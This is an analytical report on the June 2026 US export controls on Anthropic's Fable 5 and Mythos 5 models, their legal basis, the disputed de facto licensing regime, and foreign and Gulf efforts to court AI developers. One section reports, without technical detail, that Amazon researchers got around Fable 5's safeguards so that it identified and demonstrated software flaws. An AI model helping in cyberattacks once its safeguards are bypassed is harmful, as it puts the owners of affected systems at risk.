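Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using the company's two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce imposed the controls on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments about future releases. No court decided whether the controls were lawful. By the time they ended, OpenAI had limited the release of its next model at the government's request.

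### The 2025 rule and the 2026 order

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports by country and would have created an export classification for the weights of advanced models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* advised companies to plan for the rule because enough of it was likely to survive the change of president. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. The classification would have applied to exporting copies of the weights, but not to using a model that ran on its owner's computers.

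The administration became more cautious after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at finding software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI security, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with anyone else. The original proposal was 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order also disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models.

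### The release and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

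Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June with concerns about the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, later declined to confirm a similar press report. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported.

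The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the outlet's first report on the order, cites an administration official who said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and just asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

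The two sides dispute even small details. The official who spoke to Fox Business said Anthropic had claimed Dario Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The company's side denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both sides seem to agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before sending the company a legal order.

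The order came that afternoon in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone but kept its older models available.

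The shutdown came at a bad time for the company, which had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier. Its latest valuation was more than $900 billion.

### "Recklessness" and Anthropic's reply

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Another official complained to Axios that the company had released the model knowing that someone might get past its safeguards. Anthropic had said so at the launch, because it thinks no developer can currently make such safeguards perfect. It also said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. American and British government testers and outside companies had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the release.

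Anthropic mainly replied that the government had misjudged the weakness. When it ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how one flaw could be exploited, and all of the models Anthropic tried, at least eight, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

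Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Amazon would not discuss the details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, describing the weakness as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless CAISI thought the model was too dangerous even with strong safeguards.

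One official did give Axios a reason of that kind, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. This argument is stronger than the one about Amazon's discovery because it doesn't depend on how serious that weakness was. But it is also an argument for delaying the release, and the government had been testing Fable 5 for weeks before 9 June. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the reported weakness added little to what attackers could already do, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

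### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides kept talking daily. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

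Lutnick partly eased the controls on 26 June with a second letter. It allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter made no such exemption for Fable 5. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could therefore use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

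On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company specified that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

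Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so closing a gap that Anthropic considered minor made the model slightly less useful to its customers.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. The full terms of the commitments are also secret. Anthropic now has a strong reason to consult officials before it releases another model.

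### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations let it tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce does this through private "is-informed" letters, which it has also sent to the chipmaker Nvidia, most recently in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

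Neither power fits the order well. The second concerns listed countries, but the order applied to people from every country. That breadth could be defended on practical grounds, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in a Canadian's name, but the officer could just as easily use an American's name, and the order did not restrict Americans' access.

The Act requires Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. The members of Congress asked whether it had done so. Kessler later said that is-informed letters do not need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may settle the procedure for the letters, but it doesn't answer the members' question about identifying an emerging technology.

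A bigger problem is that export controls apply to exports, and customers who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive a copy of it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

The weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. But they stay on computers that Anthropic uses, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers.

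The model's answers are a second possibility. The law covers information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but not particular answers or the controlled items they might help build. An order about dangerous answers would also not need to stop a foreign lawyer from summarising contracts with Fable 5.

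The order restricted access to the running model. Commerce had told companies in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The House passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it. The bill alone is weak evidence, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has, but Commerce's own opinions support the same conclusion.

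The risk of distillation probably doesn't turn a conversation with Fable 5 into a transfer of its weights. Commerce could argue that access is almost as good as a copy because rivals can imitate a model through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreign national in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to that code.

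Rozenshtein thinks the order had a more plausible legal basis than the Pentagon's designation. That is fair when the order is applied to the models' weights. But for the millions of customers who only typed questions, Harvard Law Review's description of the government's position as "a considerable stretch" seems more accurate.

### What a court might have decided

Anthropic complied with the order. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, is an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and employs developers in Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after access returned,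 according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Legion's argument about the limits of the Act was probably the best one available, because a judge could accept it without deciding how dangerous Fable 5 was. Harvard Law Review also mentions an exception for software that is already widely available. This would work only as a fallback, because a challenger would first have to lose the argument that using a model is different from receiving it, and then argue that the public had already received Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to too few organisations to qualify for the exception.

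Anthropic might also have claimed retaliation, as it did against the Pentagon, but the claim would have been weaker this time. In Anthropic's favor, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the complaint about Fable 5 came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

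A quick win in court would have been difficult anyway. The Washington appeals court had already refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered that case. The export controls ended after 18 days, before any judge had to decide whether to suspend them.

### A laboratory where one employee in five is a foreign person

The order restricted Anthropic's staff as well as its customers, and the government's legal position was stronger on staff. An employee who opens the weights receives the technology itself, so the deemed-export rule probably applies. An employee who only sends the model questions is in much the same legal position as a customer.

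Anthropic said that the order covered "any foreign national", but Lutnick's term, "foreign person", is narrower because it excludes people with green cards. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, of whom 350 are not American citizens. If 150 of these have green cards, the other 200 are foreign persons. Suppose also that 60 of those 200 handle model weights in their jobs, and that the government restricts the laboratory's newest model.

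| Work | Order covers only the weights and technical details | Order covers any use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting, copying or inspecting the weights | 60 people stop | 60 people stop |
| Explaining unpublished design details to a foreign colleague | Stops | Stops |
| Writing code with the model's help | Everyone continues | 200 people switch to an older model |
| Testing the safeguards by sending requests | Everyone continues | Foreign testers stop |
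| Running shared tools that call the model automatically | Continues | Stops for foreign users until the laboratory reroutes their requests |
| Training a new model from scratch | Continues | Continues, but foreign staff lose the newest model's help |

The controls would affect a larger share of teams than the one in five people they cover. If the 200 people are spread at random, about 33 percent of five-person teams (0.8⁵) would include none of them, and the other two-thirds would have at least one member who could not use the newest model. About 11 percent of ten-person teams would have no foreign person.

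A laboratory could identify its foreign employees much faster than its foreign customers, because it has its employees' immigration records. Checking its internal software would be harder. Greenberg Traurig warns that foreign staff may reach a restricted model indirectly, through programming tools or AI agents that send requests to it automatically. An engineer might not know which model a tool uses. The laboratory would probably have to shut off some shared tools for everybody while it checked them.

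Anthropic could also apply for licences to cover individual employees. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian would count as Canadian. Officials would presumably approve a licence for that engineer more readily than one for a Chinese citizen, but a licence that took three weeks would have come too late to help in June.

Rozenshtein points out that restrictions on staff could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. They would also make American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers. Officials seem to have recognised at least the first danger, because their first concession exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5.

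### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial concession, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began the announcement with "Bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company did not want officials' vetting of early users to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to get to a broader release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broader release.

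OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. The delay was also short, at about twelve days. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and refusing could have put GPT-5.6 under the same controls.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Officials described it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it the same day, relying on several unnamed sources. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are among the most advanced and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.

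During the 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This makes the tests more realistic, but the review then delays a product the company could otherwise start selling. Fenwick notes that the total delay can exceed 30 days, because trusted partners normally get a period of access between the review and the public release.

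Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign adversaries. The government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Open models may have seemed less urgent because the most capable American models are closed. Restricting publication would also be harder to reconcile with the administration's promise not to burden developers.

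Companies that officials did not invite to the meeting still don't know the rules. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry worry these companies will stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

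The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments on safety inside the companies. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

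### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now has a de facto licensing system. He applies that term to the unpublished framework in *The Many Open Questions*, an article published by Lawfare in October (Conner 2026), and makes the fuller argument in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts there that no single step created such a system, but notes that the administration punished one company, got another to limit its release, and then approved that company's wider launch. He thinks the controls on Anthropic now work as an implicit threat against every future model.

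This view extends beyond the administration's usual opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto approval system on 26 June, and its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the action against Anthropic as the preclearance system that the order had disclaimed. That isn't quite accurate, because the government recalled Fable 5 after it was already on sale. Still, a company that has seen one recall will want approval before its next release.

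The disclaimer gives companies less protection than it seems to. It provides that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, which limits only the powers that can be read into that section of the order. Commerce can still use its powers under other laws. Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, so it arguably complied with the disclaimer while defeating its apparent purpose.

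Another article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would immediately block an attempt with no plausible legal basis. That may well be correct as a matter of law. But the June order kept two models offline for more than two weeks before the parties settled, and a developer that loses its newest product for even a month may prefer making commitments to waiting for a judge.

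The best evidence for Conner's argument comes from Kessler, the government's head of export controls. A congressman asked whether officials could compel the next developer to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure. After that answer, a company can hardly treat the procedure as optional.

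The comparison with licensing has limits. Developers do not formally need permission, and many companies with less advanced models will probably never take part. The framework also does not cover open models. The only public cases are one recall and one limited release, both from June, and neither shows what officials would do if a company declined a review under the finished framework. Still, "de facto licensing" is a fair description for the few American developers of closed frontier models, because releasing a model against the government's wishes now carries a risk that most of them could not accept.

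An ordinary licensing law would protect these developers better. It would normally specify which models need approval and how long a decision may take, and developers could challenge a refusal. Amodei had called for something similar days before Lutnick's letter, arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with safeguards against political favouritism. Conner also wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Conner warns that under the present system an administration could secretly give only its own party early access to a new model before an election.

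Foreign customers have even less protection than American developers. They lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a letter they could not see, and they had no part in the talks that restored it. By October it was still unclear whether the framework would let American developers share new models with foreign governments before release.

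## European and Asian offers to host Anthropic

In June 2026, while the American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still in force, Austria asked the European Union to host Anthropic. Britain had courted the company since March, and Australia, South Korea and Singapore signed cooperation agreements with it during the year. Only Austria's proposal came close to offering a new headquarters. Britain mainly wanted a larger branch office and a share listing, while South Korea and Singapore got branch offices with their agreements. No government publicly obtained a guarantee that its agencies could keep using the models if the US government objected, although the June controls had just given them a good reason to want one.

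### Austria's letter

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, proposing to "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, 2026). In the letter, which the Austrian government released on 28 June, Pröll said Europe could offer legal certainty, market access, capital and "a set of values that suits this company" (Stanciuc, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026).

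Pröll did not explain how this could happen, and news reports of the letter mention no budget, site or legal form. The word "participation" is also unclear. If it translates the German *Beteiligung*, which can mean a shareholding, Pröll may have wanted Europeans to buy part of the company.

Anthropic already had most of what Pröll offered. It was selling to European customers, and it had raised $30 billion in one funding round in February. It lacked legal certainty in June, but Europe could provide that only if American law did not apply to the company.

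Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the proposal. No public reply from the Commission or another member state is known, though they may have answered privately. Two weeks before the letter, a Commission spokesman had said that measures such as the export controls should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen wrote the next day that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, as News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reported. The Commission apparently wanted to regain access in the short term and have European technology in the long term. Earlier in June it had proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies.

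The letter also came late. The Commerce Department had started easing the controls two days earlier, and it lifted them two days afterwards.

### Britain's approach

London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Dario Amodei in early March, as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Khan called the Pentagon's behaviour "a clear attempt to intimidate and punish Anthropic", according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. The BBC described the letter as an invitation to expand in London, while City AM's article was titled *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. Khan had little to offer Anthropic because a mayor of London has no power over visas, company law or national taxes.

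Officials at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew up proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in both London and the United States. The prime minister's office supported the work. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* attributes this account to unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. One of them called the dual listing "the dream". A London listing could bring in European investors, as AI News pointed out, but it would not make Anthropic a British company.

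In mid-April Anthropic announced a new London office of 158,000 square feet with room for about 800 people. The company had just over 200 employees in the city, 60 of them AI researchers, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* quotes Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, crediting Britain's ambitious companies, its institutions' understanding of AI safety and its talent pool.

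British officials probably deserve little of the credit for Anthropic's London expansion. They had planned to present their proposals when Amodei visited in late May, more than a month after the expansion was announced, and companies usually spend months negotiating a lease of that size. OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, also took space in London, with 88,500 square feet for more than 500 people. Anthropic was growing elsewhere too. It had announced 200 more jobs in Dublin in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is expanding its London office to 158,000 square feet* (2026). In January, before the dispute became a public fight, it was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026).

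### The agreements with Australia, South Korea and Singapore

Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared intentions, with each of the three governments.

| Country | Date in 2026 | What the two sides plan to do | Offices and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 April | Exchange findings with the AI Safety Institute; plan for energy and data centres | Anthropic will "explore" a larger presence; A$3 million in research partnerships |
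| South Korea | Mid-June | Test model safety in Korean; share information on AI-enabled cyber threats | New Seoul office; Claude access for up to 60 academic researchers |
| Singapore | Mid-October | Exchange knowledge on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response | New Singapore office; no published sum or headcount |

The Australian agreement shows how little such a document can promise. According to its text (Australian Government, 2026), the agreement has no legal effect, gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing and commits neither side to any later arrangement. It also doesn't promise Australia access to any model. The research money Anthropic (2026) announced at the same time is tiny for a company of its size.

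Australia's interest in Anthropic did not begin with the Pentagon dispute. An Australian Government briefing released under freedom of information law lists a meeting with the company in August 2025. It also records that an assistant minister discussed Anthropic's investment plans with Amodei in India on 18 February 2026, six days before Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic the Pentagon's ultimatum.

South Korea's agreement came within a week of the order that cut off foreign users, and Anthropic opened its Seoul office that same week (Anthropic, 2026). The company had been planning the office for months, so the timing was probably a coincidence. It was awkward, though, because the Seoul staff were selling a product line whose two newest models nobody in Korea could use.

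*Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann signed the agreement with the top civil servant at Singapore's digital ministry. OpenAI had offered Singapore much more in May, committing about 200 jobs and, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, more than S$300 million.

Singapore also has a financial stake in Anthropic through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which first invested in September 2025 and led the $30 billion round in February 2026, according to VOI's *Anthropic Starts Recruitment in Singapore*. The investment did not protect Singapore's users, who lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. More than 1,500 engineers at the government's technology agency now use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so another shutdown could disrupt government work.

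### Governments that asked for access

Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for several days to exempt Britain from the June order, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). Officials indicated that they were more likely to ease the controls for all countries than for allies alone, and two weeks later they eased them for all countries. Britain got no earlier relief despite its close alliance with the United States, its 200 Anthropic employees and a planned office for 800.

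Some governments want access to models to test them before release. On 12 June, the day of the American order, Singapore and Microsoft agreed to look for ways to access frontier models for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). Singapore was worried about Claude Mythos Preview, which Microsoft did not make, so the agreement was an indirect way to examine it.

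Britain's AI Security Institute had a much better arrangement, but it depended on Anthropic's goodwill. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first letting the institute test it, the first time it had left the institute out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that the company declined to submit its latest model. The unpublished American framework for pre-release reviews may have discouraged Anthropic from sharing the model, but this is speculation.

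The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers and request access to their models. Constantin reported that the office has still struggled to get that access, including to Mythos.

To guarantee its access to Claude, a foreign government would need a copy of the weights on computers it controls, similar to the Pentagon's arrangement. A British ministry with such a copy could keep using it even if Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off access, though it would get no updates. But Washington could forbid the export of the weights, and Anthropic would have to trust the ministry to guard them. A government that can accept a less capable model can avoid both problems by downloading one with published weights.

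### Whether Anthropic could move to Europe

American researchers can leave the United States without permission, unlike the Chinese researchers who reportedly need approval to travel. European governments would have to issue work permits to Anthropic's American staff and their families, which is slow but manageable. Persuading employees to move would be harder, and Anthropic would probably lose many of the people who make it worth hosting. Foreign employees with green cards could lose their American residency by settling abroad, and anyone who preferred to stay in San Francisco could take a job at a competitor there.

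Since the United States abandoned its 2025 rule on model weights and withdrew the June order, no published American rule specifically requires a licence to send Anthropic's weights to Europe. That could change quickly, because the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the June controls. American export law also continues to cover American technology after it leaves the country, so Anthropic could move to Vienna and still need the US government's permission to pass its existing models on to others.

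In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to one million AI chips, with well over a gigawatt of power due in 2026. The next month it announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the United States. The EU's main answer on computing power is its planned "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running AI models. In November Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

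When the Commission proposed the gigafactories in 2025, it described sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Seven such sites would have about 700,000 chips, fewer than Anthropic could get from its Google deal alone. The comparison is rough because chips differ a lot in power, but to match that deal Europe would need to give one American company roughly everything it plans to build. The gigafactories are supposed to serve European start-ups, industry and researchers. They would probably also use American-designed chips, whose export Washington could block. Anthropic could rent European data centres from Amazon or Google instead, but those companies also have to obey American orders.

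Anthropic is a Delaware company, and its directors and shareholders would have to agree to move its legal seat. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, would not want a fight with Washington over the move. The tax benefits would also be limited, because American law generally still taxes a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. European governments could try to gain influence by buying shares instead, but at Anthropic's valuation of more than $900 billion, the entire gigafactory budget would buy less than 5 percent of them. The United States could also review or block a purchase large enough to give control.

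Moving its legal seat abroad would probably not help Anthropic much. Moving to Singapore did not free Manus from Beijing's control, and Anthropic's ties to the United States are far stronger than Manus's ties to China were.

European regulation is a weaker objection to Anthropic moving there than it looks. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell models in Europe wherever they are based, so Anthropic already has to comply with it. The company also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Moving would add European employment law and give regulators easier access to its offices and staff, but the main rules for its models would stay the same.

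The sceptics are therefore right to doubt that Anthropic would move its headquarters. The German report *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) called the chances slim, and Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, also doubted that the idea was realistic. Anthropic would need Washington's cooperation over its model weights, its chips and probably its shareholders, and if it had that cooperation, it would have little reason to leave.

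### Offers as bargaining power and insurance

Pröll expected these doubts and replied that the ease of the move was not the real question. An offer might be useful even if nobody moves. Anthropic can't credibly threaten to move its headquarters to Vienna, but it can put its next thousand jobs in London or Dublin, which American officials might not like.

American officials also have foreign customers to consider. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "a hammer blow to the trustworthiness of US technology". Officials had just been in Delhi promoting US chips, models and applications to governments already worried about depending on them. Each foreign invitation to Anthropic shows Washington that those governments are looking for alternatives.

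There is little sign that this pressure has worked so far. The export controls ended after Anthropic made commitments to the Commerce Department. The company also seems more interested in repairing relations with Washington than in leaving. In August it hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first head of global affairs, responsible for relations with the American government (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

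A branch office is more useful to a host government as insurance than as leverage, mainly because of the people in it. If the US government cut off foreign access again, Anthropic's London researchers might lose access to the newest models, but they would keep their tacit knowledge and could take jobs at a British laboratory. For this purpose, 60 researchers are more valuable to Britain than several hundred sales staff.

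If Britain attracted these researchers, it would need somewhere for them to work. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argues that the country cannot rely on its allies and must improve start-up funding and build more of its own technology. The government has announced a state-backed AI research laboratory with £40 million (about $53 million) in funding. That is less than the reported cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

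## Gulf states' investments and data centres for American developers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money and land to offer American developers, whereas Austria's invitation to Anthropic came without a budget or a site. The two Gulf states want data centres on their soil, shares in the companies, access to the models and training for their people, but they don't ask the developers to move their headquarters. By late 2026 investors backed by the two states had put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The UAE was also building what it hoped would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. The US government still has a lot of influence over who may receive the chips for these data centres.

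### What the Gulf offers and what it wants

The two governments control large investment funds, cheap energy and empty land, and they can approve big projects quickly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States. The difference is only about two months, so the money and energy probably attract developers more than the speed does.

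Both countries want an industry that can outlast oil. Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle, has said the first phase of the Emirati campus could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models.

Trained people are harder to get. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workforce studied there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. Microsoft (2025) has promised to train a million people in the UAE by the end of 2027. So far it has named 120,000 government employees, 175,000 students and 39,000 teachers, who are more likely to learn to use AI than to build it. Microsoft has also opened an engineering centre in Abu Dhabi, but it had nearly 100 engineers in the country in late 2025, a small base for learning how to build frontier models.

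### Microsoft and G42

The first big deal was an American investment in the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42's chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president.

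G42 had to loosen its ties to China first. It had held a stake in ByteDance and worked with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker that Washington has blacklisted. In 2023 it reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department to cut back in China or face possible penalties, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times late that year. The Microsoft deal required G42 to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its systems, according to a New York Times report cited in Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*.

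American officials may have had a more specific worry. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times later reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The allegation rests on unnamed sources.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which binds only the two companies, though they consulted both governments in drawing it up. G42 must check who uses Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train models on it. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries, according to a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Microsoft can therefore enforce the agreement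 outside the Emirati courts, but it would have to notice the breach and then punish a company it partly owns.

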